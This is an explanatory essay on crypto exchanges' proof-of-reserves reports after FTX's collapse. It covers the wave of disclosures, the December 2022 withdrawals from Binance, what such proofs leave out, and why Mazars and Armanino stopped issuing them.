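Zhao, who ran the largest exchange and had just helped bring down its main rival, probably supplied the method. The eight exchanges that followed him all promised Merkle-tree certificates in nearly the same words. Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, predicted that a proof from Binance could set a standard for the whole industry. Schwartz (2022) quotes her in *Binance says ‘proof of reserves’ can restore trust in the crypto industry* and also reports Carter's statement that he had found little interest before that week.

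It is harder to say how many exchanges would have promised something without Zhao's call. He made it the same day FTX halted withdrawals, so the timing doesn't show which event prompted the promises. Gate.io's accountants had also started their report before he spoke.

Binance had its own reasons to lead. It was a private company with no clear home country, under investigation by the US Justice Department, and FTX's failure drew attention to it. Yadav suggested that the announcement was partly a way to head off harsh regulation. Carter approved of that approach, arguing that regulators might go easier on exchanges that showed good faith by proving their reserves. Three days after his tweet, Zhao told a conference in Indonesia that regulators were going to focus on this issue and were right to do so. The wish to get ahead of regulators explains why a leading exchange would call for proof of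 reserves, but not why smaller exchanges followed overnight, since no new law was that close.

### When silence becomes a confession

Economists have a more general explanation for waves of disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of what they sell, buyers will assume the worst of those who don't. The best sellers therefore disclose first, and the next best follow so that buyers don't mistake them for worse ones, a process called "unraveling".

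Suppose exchanges' reserve ratios are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Customers know this but can't see any particular exchange's ratio. If no exchange publishes, customers assume each one has the average, 50%, so every exchange above 50% gains by proving its ratio. Once those have published, customers know that the rest are between 0% and 50%, and assume 25%. Now every exchange above 25% gains by publishing too. This continues until only the exchange with the lowest ratio has nothing to gain from publishing.

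If publishing is expensive, the unravelling stops earlier. Call the cost of a proof c, and let b be what an exchange gains from each percentage point that customers add to their estimate. If everyone below some ratio t keeps quiet, customers assume that a silent exchange has t/2. An exchange exactly at t would gain b × (t − t/2) by publishing, and it is indifferent when that equals the cost:

t = 2c/b

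Suppose a proof costs $300,000 and each point is worth only $5,000 because customers hardly think about reserves. Then t is 120%, and no exchange publishes, not even one that holds every coin it owes. If a panic raises the value of a point to $50,000, t falls to 12% and nearly every exchange publishes. The figures are invented, but the model shows how exchanges could ignore proofs for years and then rush to publish them, even though neither the method nor its cost had changed.

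Much of what happened in November fits this explanation. Kraken, which had little to hide, had published proof of reserves before the crisis, while FTX and the failed crypto lender Celsius had not. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Schwartz that FTX "would never adopt something like this". Hacken, a security firm that sells reviews of reserves, described the mood as "If they can't show the client's funds – they are frauds!"

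But the model works only if a bad exchange can't imitate the disclosures, and two of the three kinds were easy to imitate. Any exchange, including FTX, could have promised a proof within a month. Wallet lists were only a little better. The invented exchange in the first section, which had lent out 600 of its customers' 1,000 bitcoins, could have published a truthful list showing the other 400, and customers who didn't know what it owed would have had no reason to worry. Only the Merkle proofs and accountants' reports could begin to distinguish an exchange that held all its customers' coins from one that didn't, and those came weeks after the promises. So unravelling may explain why exchanges went on to publish proofs and reports, but it's a poor explanation of the promises, which look more like imitation.

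Coinbase isn't on Carter's list, yet it lost fewer deposits than Binance did that December. Its customers could rely on its audited accounts instead. Customers seem to have withdrawn money over a missing proof of reserves only when an exchange offered no other evidence of its finances.

### Dashboards, and the cost of joining in

Public trackers made it easier to notice which exchanges had not disclosed their reserves. Nansen and another data site, DefiLlama, showed exchanges' holdings, and CoinGecko, a price-comparison site, added a reserves tab to each exchange's profile. Glassnode's *Introducing Proof-of-Reserve Exchange Metrics* (2022) counted nine major exchanges that had disclosed at least some of their addresses by November 30, and Glassnode put their balances on a free dashboard.

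These trackers appeared after the first promises, so they can't have caused them, but they may have influenced the form that disclosure took. A dashboard needs wallet addresses, and those were what exchanges disclosed first. Kitco reported that several exchanges asked for a dashboard like Binance's after seeing it. Binance's dashboard showed a "net worth" of $72.7 billion, but this was the value of the coins in known wallets, and most of those coins belonged to customers. Glassnode was more careful, warning that its figures left out liabilities and that the addresses were often a small subset of an exchange's wallets.

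Carter's list could have put more useful pressure on exchanges, because Carter graded the quality of their proofs. He placed Binance's bitcoin-only proof in the lowest of three groups and its February 2023 version, which covered 24 assets, in the middle group. But Binance had announced most of those improvements in November, so the grade is unlikely to have prompted them.

Cost explains well why exchanges published the simplest disclosures first. Binance published a wallet list two days after Zhao's tweet, a Merkle proof for one coin after 17 days and an accountant's report after 29. Crypto.com also took four weeks to go from a dashboard to an accountant's report. Few accounting firms knew how to do the work, and Carter said that Armanino, one of those that did, was already inundated with requests. An exchange could therefore join in almost at once, for almost no money, and decide later how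 much further to go. Fewer exchanges would surely have volunteered if Zhao had called for full audits.

### The first withdrawals

The early disclosures did not stop customers from leaving. Blockworks reported in *Crypto Exchange 'Proof of Reserves' Not Calming Investor Fears* that by Monday, November 14, the totals on the Crypto.com and OKX dashboards, which had been live for two or three days, had fallen by a combined $850 million. OKX's total fell from $6 billion to under $5.8 billion, and more than $500 million flowed out of Crypto.com over the weekend. Falling coin prices also lower a dashboard's total, so the drop can overstate withdrawals, but Blockworks attributed it to investors removing funds.

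Disclosure may even have made things worse for Crypto.com. Its dashboard showed that 20% of its reserves were in Shiba Inu, a coin that began as a joke. Kris Marszalek, the chief executive, explained that customers had bought the coins and Crypto.com was storing them. That is a good answer, since an exchange that owes Shiba Inu should hold Shiba Inu, but it doesn't reassure people at a glance. The same weekend, Marszalek had to explain why Crypto.com had sent about $400 million of ether to Gate.io in October. He called it a mistake, and Gate.io had returned the coins. Yadav had warned of a similar risk: when the public rather than a regulator watches a firm's reserves, an alarming detail can set off the run that the disclosure was meant to prevent.

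Nobody knows how much money customers would have withdrawn without the dashboards. Withdrawals continued across the industry that month, and Financial Advisor reported that many of the disclosures left out liabilities and didn't show whether exchanges had pledged their coins as collateral. Customers who noticed these omissions had good reason to stay worried.

### Binance in December

Mazars' proof-of-reserves report on Binance came out on December 7. Five days later, customers were pulling money out of Binance faster than out of any other exchange. Published figures for the withdrawals range from $902 million to $6 billion, mainly because they cover different periods and different coins.

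| Net outflow | Period | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| $902 million | 24 hours to late December 12 | Nansen |
| Almost $2 billion | 24 hours to the morning of December 13 | Nansen |
| $3.7 billion | Week to the morning of December 13 | Nansen |
| $1.14 billion | 12 hours | Binance |
| Up to $3 billion | December 13 | Nansen |
| 40,353 bitcoins | December 13 | CryptoQuant, another data firm |
| About $6 billion | 72 hours that week | Binance |

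CoinDesk (2022) published the lowest figure, and Bloomberg's *Binance Hit by Crypto Outflows as FTX’s Fall Shakes Exchanges* (2022) published the next two. Zhao tweeted the $1.14 billion figure as the day's withdrawals. Binance later said it covered 12 hours, in a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Binance Founder Reassures After $1 Billion Withdrawn In A Day*. PYMNTS reported Nansen's higher estimate for December 13, and the Cyprus Mail reported the $6 billion figure.

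Nansen did not track bitcoin at the time, so its figures leave out the 40,353 bitcoins that CryptoQuant counted. At about $17,000 each, those were worth nearly $700 million. Adding them to Nansen's $3 billion gives close to $4 billion for December 13 alone, which makes Binance's own total of $6 billion over three days believable. But on December 15, Bloomberg reported a Nansen average of $272 million a day over the previous week, or $1.9 billion in all, about half of what Nansen had given for the week ending two days earlier. Returning deposits or revised data might explain the difference.

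Nansen put Binance's remaining reserves at $60 billion or more, so customers had withdrawn roughly a tenth of the total. Binance paid them, but it paused withdrawals of the stablecoin USDC for some hours. It had been converting customers' USDC into its own stablecoin and needed American banks to open before it could convert enough back. Binance later said it had passed an "extreme stress test". This was weak evidence that it held all its customers' coins, since an exchange with only 40% of them could have paid the same withdrawals.

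CoinDesk linked the withdrawals to concerns about Mazars's proof-of-reserves report, whose narrow scope Powell and others had criticized. If that is right, a report published to reassure customers had given them a new reason to leave. But other events could also have started the rush. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried on December 12. Andrew Thurman, an analyst at Nansen, blamed reports about the Justice Department's investigation of Binance and the news that Jump, a large trading firm, had been withdrawing heavily without depositing anything.

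The withdrawals then slowed without any new proof. Nansen's daily figure had fallen to $239 million by December 15, and CryptoQuant's figure for December 14 was 3,279 bitcoin. News of Mazars's pause came on December 16. *Mazars Pauses Work on Crypto Clients* (Steinhardt, 2022) quotes a Binance spokesperson confirming that Binance could no longer work with Mazars. It probably helped most that people who asked for their coins got them.

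Prices are poor evidence of whether the disclosures calmed customers. BNB, whose value depends partly on confidence in Binance, fell by as much as 7.1% on December 13 but was up 1.2% by mid-afternoon in London. Bitcoin and ether also rose after encouraging news about American inflation, so BNB's recovery may have had little to do with Binance. Binance also kept its traders, and its daily trading volume in the first week of December was more than eight times Coinbase's, compared with about seven times in late October. But FTX's former customers had to trade somewhere, so this is weak evidence that they trusted Binance's proof.

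### Later scares, and what researchers have measured

Binance's reserve reports covered far more coins by 2023, but customers still withdrew funds after bad legal news. *Coinbase and Binance each see net outflows of more than $1 billion* (Weiss, 2023) reports that Binance had net outflows of more than $1 billion within 24 hours of the SEC suing it on June 5, 2023. Coinbase, which had audited accounts but no proof of reserves, lost a similar sum. Customers were presumably afraid of what the government might do to both companies, a risk that neither audited accounts nor reserve reports address.

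Another wave of withdrawals followed in November 2023, when Zhao pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-money-laundering law and stepped down as head of Binance. Customers withdrew $300 million in bitcoin alone in 24 hours. But Fortune (2023) reported that about $1.6 billion in bitcoin had left Binance earlier that month with no particular news to explain it. A change of a few hundred million dollars after a reserve report would therefore be hard to attribute to the report.

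Academic work on the period has mostly measured the effect of FTX's collapse rather than of the disclosures. *On The Quality Of Cryptocurrency Markets* (2021, later extended to cover FTX) compares two centralized exchanges, Binance and Kraken, with two versions of Uniswap, a decentralized exchange where people trade from their own wallets. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in Uniswap's daily trading volume after FTX's bankruptcy from the change on the centralized exchanges, so that a slump affecting all crypto trading largely cancels out. In the two months after the bankruptcy, trading on the centralized exchanges fell relative to trading on Uniswap.

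Kraken had published proofs before those two months, and Binance published during them. Any reassurance the reports gave traders was not enough to offset the damage from FTX. The drop might have been worse without the reports, but the comparison cannot test this because it includes no centralized exchange without a proof. The Austrian study does not isolate the reports' effect either, because it examines deposits and withdrawals around FTX's failure, not around the release of any reserve report.

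A better test would compare withdrawals after each exchange published its report with those at similar exchanges that had not yet published. This is difficult because the exchanges made their promises at nearly the same time, so there were hardly any days when some had committed and comparable ones had not. They published their reports on more varied dates, but did not choose those dates at random. KuCoin showed its wallets because rumours were already circulating, so its withdrawals might have slowed afterwards because the wallets reassured people or because the rumours died down.

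Asking customers directly has so far provided little evidence of whether the reports calmed them. OKX ran two Twitter polls in 2023 and announced that 84% of respondents considered monthly reports somewhat or very important. But people who answer an exchange's poll about its own reports are hardly typical customers, and someone can consider a report important without leaving money on an exchange because of it.

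## What can a proof of reserves leave out?

A proof of reserves compares the amount an exchange holds with the amount it owes customers, for each type of coin, at a single moment. Even if the exchange leaves out no customers and hides no negative balances, it can pass this test and still be unable to pay everyone it owes.

### Insolvent at 105%

Suppose an exchange's customers have deposited 1,000 bitcoins, priced at $20,000 each, and $10 million in cash. The exchange publishes a reserve report for bitcoin only. At the snapshot it controls 1,050 bitcoins, a reserve ratio of 105%. But it borrowed 150 of those coins from a trading firm the day before, and it has only $6 million in the bank. It also holds some of its own tokens, which it values at $8 million, although a quick sale would raise about $1 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

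| | Exchange's own books | With the token at its sale value | Covered by the bitcoin report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoins held | 21 | 21 | Yes |
| Money in the bank | 6 | 6 | No |
| Its own token | 8 | 1 | No |
| Bitcoins owed to customers | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Dollars owed to customers | 10 | 10 | No |
| Owed to the trading firm | 3 | 3 | No |
| Assets minus debts | +2 | −5 | No |

Both numbers in the bitcoin report are true, but the exchange is $5 million short. When it returns the borrowed coins, its reserve ratio drops to 90%. Customers won't find out until the next snapshot, and they may not find out then. If the exchange failed and all its creditors ranked equally, each would get back about 85 cents on the dollar.

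### Debts, pledges and borrowed coins

Debts to lenders matter even when an exchange holds all its customers' coins, because it could use those coins to repay a lender who demands the money. Alameda's loans at times totalled more than $10 billion, and when lenders called in many of them in May and June 2022, Alameda took several billion dollars more of FTX customers' assets to repay them. These findings come from the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), a settlement with the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. A list of FTX's wallets from April 2022 would not have shown customers Alameda's loans.

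An exchange can also pledge coins as collateral while keeping the keys. It can still produce valid signatures, but the lender may have first claim on the coins. Wise (2026) points out in *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* that Crypto.com's December 2022 report showed the exchange had the assets but included no audited statement that they were free of other claims. Wise adds that most such reports have the same gap.

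Borrowed coins are just as hard to spot, since the loan agreement isn't on the blockchain. Saggese and colleagues warn that exchanges could lend each other coins for one-time proofs. Provisions uses matching codes to reveal when two exchanges count the same coins, but these would not catch an exchange that borrowed from a trading firm, because trading firms don't publish proofs. PwC's *Does «Proof of Reserves» provide meaningful trust and transparency?* adds that somebody else may share control of the keys. It concludes that only a full audit of the whole corporate group covers these risks, which is hard to dispute even though PwC sells such audits.

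### Dressing up for the snapshot

Window dressing means borrowing or moving assets so that they are present at the snapshot and gone afterwards. The best-documented case of moving money in time for a check involves Tether, a stablecoin issuer that promised it held a dollar for every token it had issued. In 2017 Tether hired an accounting firm to compare its tokens with its cash on September 15, a date Tether had chosen in advance. On that day its sister company, the exchange Bitfinex, moved $382,064,782 into a bank account that Tether had just opened, according to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*.

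About 442 million tokens were in circulation that day. Tether's only cash outside the new account was in a trust account run by its general counsel, and that account held at most $61.5 million over the summer. So Tether's own accounts covered at most 14% of its tokens before the transfer and roughly 100% after it.

The CFTC describes the money Bitfinex moved to Tether before the accountants' review as part of Tether's reserves, which Bitfinex had been keeping mixed with its own and its customers' funds. The order does not state that the money was moved out again after the review. In The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million*, a former federal prosecutor speaking for the companies stresses that New York's investigators never found that Tether had issued tokens without backing. But the accountants' figure would have led readers to think Tether normally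 kept that cash in its own name. The CFTC (2021) found that Tether had enough in its own accounts to back its tokens on only 27.6% of days in a 26-month sample. Tether paid a $41 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### The ether that went to Gate.io

Crypto.com's $400 million transfer to Gate.io raised suspicions of the same trick. A Twitter user posted screenshots showing that Crypto.com had sent 320,000 ether to Gate.io on October 21 and that Gate.io had sent back 285,000 five to seven days later, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Crypto.com CEO admits company accidentally sent 320,000 ETH*. The 320,000 ether was about 80% of Crypto.com's total, The Block's *Crypto.com accidentally transferred $400 million worth of ETH to another exchange* reported. Gate.io had just published a proof of reserves, so some people concluded that Crypto.com had lent Gate.io the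 coins to inflate its reported reserves.

Marszalek, Crypto.com's chief executive, denied this. He said that staff had meant to move the ether to a new cold-storage address but had picked the wrong one from a list of approved addresses. That address belonged to Crypto.com's own corporate account at Gate.io. According to Fortune (2022), he said that the coins came back once Gate.io had raised the account's daily transfer limit, and that they were never at risk of being lost. He later said that all the coins had been returned. According to ForkLog, Gate.io replied that its snapshot dated from October 19, two days before the ether arrived.

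Gate.io's reply is fairly convincing. The blockchain records the time of the transfer, and ether that arrived on October 21 could not have raised a total taken on October 19. The snapshot's date comes from Gate.io and its accountants, but both would have had to lie to falsify it, and outsiders could partly check it against Gate.io's wallets.

Marszalek's explanation is worrying even if it is true. For about a week, Crypto.com held a claim on another exchange instead of most of its ether. If staff had made the same mistake two weeks later with an account at FTX, the coins could have been stuck in FTX's bankruptcy. Fortune also recalled an earlier mistaken transfer, in which Crypto.com sent $10.5 million to a woman in Melbourne and took seven months to notice.

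### Reserves in the exchange's own token

If an exchange counts its own token, such as FTT or BNB, as a reserve against other debts, that reserve loses its value just when the exchange needs it.

The market price also overstates what a large holding is worth. If an exchange keeps 90 million of its tokens and 10 million trade at $10, it can record its holding as $900 million, but it could never sell nine times the traded supply at that price. Alameda valued its FTT at the market price without an adequate discount, although it owned a large share of the FTT in circulation. The CFTC found that Alameda also used FTT as collateral for several large loans. According to the regulator's original complaint, CFTC (2022), FTX spent a third of its trading revenue buying and destroying FTT, which supported the price.

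After FTX failed, CryptoQuant began to rate how "clean" exchanges' reserves were, based on how little they depended on the exchange's own token. *OKX Releases Proof of Reserves* (Chmiel, 2023) lists January 2023 ratings of 100% for OKX, 87% for Binance and 60% for Huobi. If these figures are shares of total reserves, Huobi held 40% of its reserves in its own token and Binance held 13%. A 90% fall in the price of each token would then have cut total reserves by 36% at Huobi and about 12% at Binance.

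A low score is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that coins are missing. Customers deposit native tokens too, and an exchange should hold the ones it owes them, just as Crypto.com should hold its customers' Shiba Inu. If the token's price falls, so does the value of that debt. The danger comes from native tokens that the exchange counts as backing for the bitcoin or dollars it owes, and CryptoQuant's measure doesn't separate the two uses. A reserve ratio for each coin does, because holding more BNB can't raise the ratio for bitcoin. A high score proves little by itself, since an exchange with one bitcoin and no native tokens would score 100%.

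### Money in banks

Signatures and addresses can't prove a bank balance, and FTX's customers had good reason to want such proof. FTX had no bank accounts for customers' money when it opened in 2019, so customers sent dollars to Alameda's accounts, some under the name North Dimension. Their FTX balances showed the deposits, but the money often stayed with Alameda. FTX's internal ledger recorded these accounts as "fiat@ftx", with a balance of up to $11 billion.

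A company may be unable to withdraw deposits that do exist. By mid-2018 Tether and Bitfinex had more than $1 billion with a payment processor registered in Panama, with no written agreement on how it should handle the accounts. The press had reported that authorities seized about $371 million of the processor's funds, and Bitfinex was having trouble making withdrawals. That November Tether sent Bitfinex $625 million from its own bank accounts, and in exchange Bitfinex had the processor credit Tether with the same amount in its ledger. The CFTC concluded that money at the processor was by then at least subject to other claims and more likely completely unavailable. The exchange left Tether's total unchanged but replaced $625 million in cash with a doubtful claim. Tether told the regulator that it had never failed to honour a redemption and that Bitfinex's parent company had repaid the full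 sum by January 2021.

### Coins and companies outside the report

If a report covers only some coins, an exchange can move a shortage to the others. An exchange that is 200 bitcoins short could sell $4 million of its customers' dogecoins, buy bitcoins with the proceeds and report that its customers' bitcoins are fully backed. Binance's first proof covered only bitcoin, so it could not have ruled this out.

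A brand that looks like one exchange may consist of many legal entities, and a customer has a claim on only one or a few of them. In FTX's case, 102 companies filed for bankruptcy. The Block reported that FTX US had $191 million in its wallets and was relying on another $155 million that related companies owed it. A list of its wallets would have shown the first sum, but not that the second was owed by companies about to fail. However, the CFTC's complaint states that a derivatives subsidiary of FTX US appears to have kept customers' money properly separate throughout.

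### Weak internal controls

A proof of reserves can leave out poor controls, which can cause a company that holds every coin to lose them later. FTX kept nearly all its coins in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, and moving them did not require approval from several people. Any one employee could have taken out millions of dollars' worth, according to The Block's account of a report by FTX's new management. FTX's written rules did not reflect these weaknesses. One FTX company had a policy from August 2021 that required two people to sign for customers' accounts and required customers' money to be kept strictly separate.

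### Looking for the coins behind a balance sheet

A company's published accounts include the debts that a proof of reserves omits. In principle, outsiders could start from the accounts and check on the blockchain that the coins exist. Saggese and colleagues tried this for four Austrian firms, out of 24 on the regulator's register at the end of 2022. The four made up about 99% of the market and had published balance sheets regularly.

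The firms did not supply their addresses, so the researchers took some from public databases that link addresses to companies and found others by making small transactions with the firms. On Bitcoin, they started from 88 addresses, used standard methods to group addresses that probably have the same owner, and ended up with about 1.6 million transactions. On Ethereum, they followed nine addresses that belonged to three of the firms.

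Even at the two firms whose data the researchers judged consistent, the coins they found only loosely matched the balance sheets. At the first firm, which runs a trading platform, they found coins worth 76% of the balance-sheet figure at the end of 2018, then 67%, 195% and 117% in the following years. At the second, the figures were 43%, 102% and 549% from 2019 to 2021. This firm doesn't hold coins for customers, so its result has little bearing on whether customers' coins are safe. At the third firm, the researchers never found more than 17% of the stated holdings. At the fourth, the numbers were comparable only in 2015 and 2016, when the firm held very little.

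Most of this could have an innocent explanation. The researchers may have found only the third firm's hot wallets and missed its cold storage, or its balance sheet may include other lines of business. Where they found too many coins, some may have belonged to the company or its owners rather than to customers. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't do this check without the firms' help, though it doesn't show much about whether Austrian firms are solvent. The method also assumes that the debts on the balance sheet are correct. Saggese and colleagues note that Austria's financial regulator already had the legal power to demand lists of addresses. They recommend that firms also label which wallets belong to customers and report their holdings of each coin more than once a year.

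### Proofs that outsiders can run

In *Don't Trust, Verify the Proof-of-Reserves*, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, tested whether exchanges' proofs meet a more basic standard. He followed the exchanges' instructions, downloaded whatever data they offered and ran their code.

| Exchange | Could he run the check? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| OKX | Yes | Signatures carry no date |
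| BitMEX | Yes | Covers only bitcoin; little documentation |
| Kraken | No | Full data and code not public |
| Deribit | No | Describes the calculation but supplies no code |
| Binance and Coinbase | No | No proof of reserves, in his view |

His verdict on Binance is odd because Binance had been publishing Merkle proofs since November 2022. He may have meant that these proofs fell short of his standard, but he doesn't explain how. He blames the poor results partly on cost and partly on the lack of a common standard.

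The tests are useful because a customer of Kraken or Deribit who gets a green tick on the exchange's own website is still trusting the exchange. But even a proof that anyone can run has all the gaps described above, so OKX's success in these tests is not evidence about its loans or bank accounts.

### Would a proof have exposed FTX?

Monperrus writes that proof of reserves could have prevented FTX's collapse. The best argument for this is Ray's finding that FTX had 105 bitcoins left and owed nearly 100,000. The run had drained FTX's wallets by then, so an earlier proof would have shown a higher reserve ratio. But the gap would have been much the same, because each withdrawal reduces an exchange's holdings and debts by the same amount. If customers had withdrawn 20,000 bitcoins in the last week, for instance, FTX would have held about 20,100 before the run and owed about 120,000, a reserve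 ratio of 17% that customers would have noticed.

However, FTX would have calculated its own liabilities, and its books were unreliable. Ray told the court that customers' accounts were probably incorrect because of Alameda's "backdoor" borrowing, according to The Block's *FTX CEO John Ray calls Sam Bankman-Fried’s zero-harm claim ‘reckless’ and ‘false’*. If Alameda had taken all the missing bitcoins by overdrawing its account, its balance would have been about −99,900 bitcoins. Including that balance in total liabilities would have reduced them to about 100 bitcoins, making the reserve ratio close to 100%.

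A proof that banned negative balances would have stopped this, and would also have defeated FTX's main effort to hide the debt in dollars. In 2022 FTX executives moved Alameda's $8 billion negative balance to an account with no obvious link to Alameda, which Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's account". A search for negative balances would have found it whatever the account was called, even though a search for Alameda would have missed it. Buterin's more flexible rule, which allows negative balances backed by collateral, might have failed if it had accepted FTT at the market price.

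FTX could also have borrowed the coins. Bitcoin was worth roughly $17,000 when FTX went bankrupt, according to Banking Dive, so 100,000 bitcoins would have been worth about $1.7 billion. Alameda had borrowed several times that amount before the crash. By November 2022 nobody would lend to the group, but by then a proof would have come too late. A report on coins alone would also have left out the dollars in Alameda's bank accounts, where much of the shortfall was.

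A wallet list or a one-off report that FTX designed itself would probably have exposed nothing. Monthly proofs covering every major coin, with no negative balances allowed and an outsider confirming the bank accounts, would very likely have forced FTX to either close the gap in its reserves or tell far riskier lies. Alameda had used customers' assets since the exchange opened, so FTX would have faced that choice as early as 2019. But proofs of reserves were voluntary, and an exchange with such a gap would not have published one. Monperrus's claim is therefore too strong for voluntary proofs.

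### What a partial check is worth

Defenders of proof of reserves accept most of these limits but say that a partial check still makes fraud harder. According to a commentary in Forkast, public wallets can warn investors early, because a sudden unexplained fall in a balance may be a sign of fraud, although the wallets may not reveal how an exchange manages or invests its reserves. Chmiel reported that Haider Rafique of OKX expected exchanges to monitor each other's proofs and the quality to improve as a result.

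The Gate.io transfer supports the defenders. A member of the public noticed that Crypto.com had moved $400 million, and within a day its chief executive had to explain a mistake the company had not announced. Nobody outside FTX could trace the dollars that customers were sending to Alameda in the same way.

How much a proof of reserves hinders fraud depends largely on the timing of the snapshot. Suppose an exchange hides a $1.7 billion gap by borrowing bitcoins for three days around each monthly report, at 10% annual interest. The loans would cost about $1.4 million per report, or $17 million a year, which is cheap for hiding a gap that large. If an outsider could demand a proof on any day without notice, the exchange would have to keep the loan all year, at a cost of $170 million. It would also need a lender willing to leave that much with it, and the lender's staff would know about the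 loan. Tether had picked the date, so it needed to move its money only once.

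## Why did accounting firms stop issuing the reports?

Two firms prepared most of the reserve reports that exchanges bought from accountants in 2022, and both stopped in the same week that December. Mazars, an international accounting group, had reported on Binance, KuCoin, Crypto.com and BingX. Armanino, a California firm, had reported on Kraken and Gate.io. They stopped for different reasons, and Mazars's are easiest to understand from its Binance report.

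### What Mazars checked

The report was a five-page letter from Mazars's South African affiliate, dated December 7. It covered only bitcoin, including "wrapped" bitcoins, which are tokens on other blockchains that each stand for a real one. *Binance POR Report 7 December 2022* (Olivier, 2022) described the work as agreed-upon procedures. Its stated purpose was to offer customers "additional transparency and reassurance", but it gave no opinion or assurance. Olivier, the Mazars partner who signed the letter, also noted that no independence requirements applied to the engagement.

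Mazars checked the totals Binance had published on November 25 against wallet balances at the last second of November 22. Its staff took a list of 20 wallet addresses from Binance, looked up the balances on four blockchains and found no difference of more than 1% from Binance's figures. One way they tested whether Binance controlled the wallets was to tell it to move a certain amount at a certain time. For wallets on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, however, they only checked that two public websites had labelled the addresses as Binance's. Olivier noted that the websites add such labels on request, without establishing who has the keys.

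The amount owed came from Binance's database. Mazars's staff read the scripts that extracted customers' balances, relied on Binance's explanation of the settings and watched Binance run them. They looked for duplicate customers, found none, and used Mazars's own software to build a Merkle tree from the results. These steps would catch a crude forgery but might miss customers' deposits that an exchange had recorded under internal accounts, because the scripts excluded those accounts.

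Mazars also tested only who controlled the coins and didn't check what they were for. In January 2023 Binance admitted that it had mistakenly kept collateral for some of its tokens in a wallet that also held customers' funds (Weiss, 2023, *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed*). With this kind of mixing, a wrapped bitcoin and the real bitcoin behind it could both be in wallets on Mazars's list. Both would then count towards Binance's total, and none of the ten steps in the letter ruled out this double counting.

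### 97% or 101%

Mazars calculated two reserve ratios, because Binance lends some customers' bitcoins to other customers.

| | Bitcoins |
|---|---|
| Held by Binance | 582,486 |
| Owed to customers | 597,602 |
| Lent to customers | 21,860 |
| Owed to customers, minus loans | 575,742 |

Dividing the coins held by everything owed gives 97%. Dividing them by the amount owed minus loans gives 101%.

Suppose Ana puts 100 bitcoins into a savings product that allows the exchange to lend them. Ben borrows 20, leaves tether worth more than the loan as collateral, and withdraws the bitcoins. The exchange now holds 80 bitcoins and owes Ana 100, a ratio of 80%. But if the exchange subtracts the 20 bitcoins Ben owes it from the 100 it owes Ana, the ratio is 100%.

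Both of Binance's ratios are correct, but only the higher one takes loans to customers into account. By the lower ratio, if every customer had asked for their bitcoins that night, Binance would have been 15,116 short, or about $245 million. It would have had to call in loans, or sell borrowers' collateral and buy bitcoins with the proceeds. The higher ratio shows that loans to customers exceeded this shortfall by 6,744 bitcoins. That margin was thin, since the 1% tolerance in Mazars's comparison allowed for errors of up to about 5,800 bitcoins.

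Blockworks' *Binance Shows 'Proof' It Has All Your Bitcoin* quotes Binance's explanation that it would be at 101% without such loans. Jesse Powell of Kraken objected that Binance was trying to prove collateral rather than reserves. His objection was reasonable, because collateral helps customers only if Binance can sell it for enough to cover the loans, and Mazars did not list the coins involved. Mazars also obtained the collateral figures from Binance and compared them with customers' debts only in aggregate. The excess collateral of thousands of borrowers could therefore have concealed a large borrower with none, like Alameda at FTX. Buterin's rule would have exposed such a borrower because it tests each account separately.

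The letter is also relevant to Powell's earlier dispute with Zhao, who had said that Binance's November proof did not count accounts with negative balances. The Merkle tree may have left those accounts out, but the total Binance published, 575,742, was the one with customers' debts subtracted.

### How a letter became an "audit"

Binance described the letter as an independent audit. When the Wall Street Journal asked about this, Patrick Hillmann, Binance's chief strategy officer, replied, "we're parroting others' descriptions", according to PYMNTS's *Binance Auditor Pauses All Work Across Crypto Markets*.

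Mazars added to the confusion by saying, in an announcement quoted by CoinDesk, that Binance controlled assets worth more than 100% of its "total platform liabilities". Mazars had examined only one of the hundreds of coins on the platform, and the ratio exceeded 100% only after it subtracted the loans. Journalists also used the word "audit" loosely. Two months later, Weiss called Mazars's letter an audit in an article about Binance's failure to get a full audit.

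Accounting experts were less impressed. Douglas Carmichael, a professor at Baruch College and former chief auditor of the PCAOB, thought the letter didn't answer investors' questions about whether the collateral was sufficient, ForkLog reported. John Reed Stark, who once ran internet enforcement at the SEC, pointed out that Mazars had not vouched for the numbers or tested Binance's financial controls. TechCabal quotes him as calling this his definition of a "red flag". Weiss mentions an accounting professor who called the report "worthless".

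Esther Mallowah of the ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, was less critical of reserve reports in general, calling them "better than nothing" in a comment quoted by Steinhardt. She seems closest to the truth, because Mazars had looked up the coins independently and reported the 97% figure. Its evidence about what Binance owed was much weaker, and it was unclear even which company was the debtor. Olivier had addressed the letter to a company in the British Virgin Islands, but Binance's executives couldn't confirm that this company was the group's parent or controlled the assets, according to ForkLog.

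### Mazars and Armanino leave

On December 15, Forbes reported that Armanino was ending its crypto audit practice. The next day, a Binance spokesperson confirmed that Mazars had paused work for all its crypto clients, according to The Block's *Mazars to pause all crypto exchange proof-of-reserves reports* (2022). Steinhardt wrote that Mazars cited concerns about "the way these reports are understood by the public".

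By then the Binance report had disappeared from both companies' websites, according to Blockworks' *As Crypto Auditors Call It Quits, What Will Take Their Place?*. Mazars had also taken down the Veritas section of its site, according to Kitco's *Auditors ditch crypto firms amid scrutiny of FTX collapse* (2022). Olivier's letter had directed Binance's customers to Veritas to check that the Merkle tree included their accounts, so they lost that check as well as the report. Binance had described the pause as temporary, but Crypto.com, another Mazars client, still displayed its December 2022 balances four years later, according to Smith (2026), in *Crypto.com’s Proof-of-Reserves Gap Fuels Transparency Questions*.

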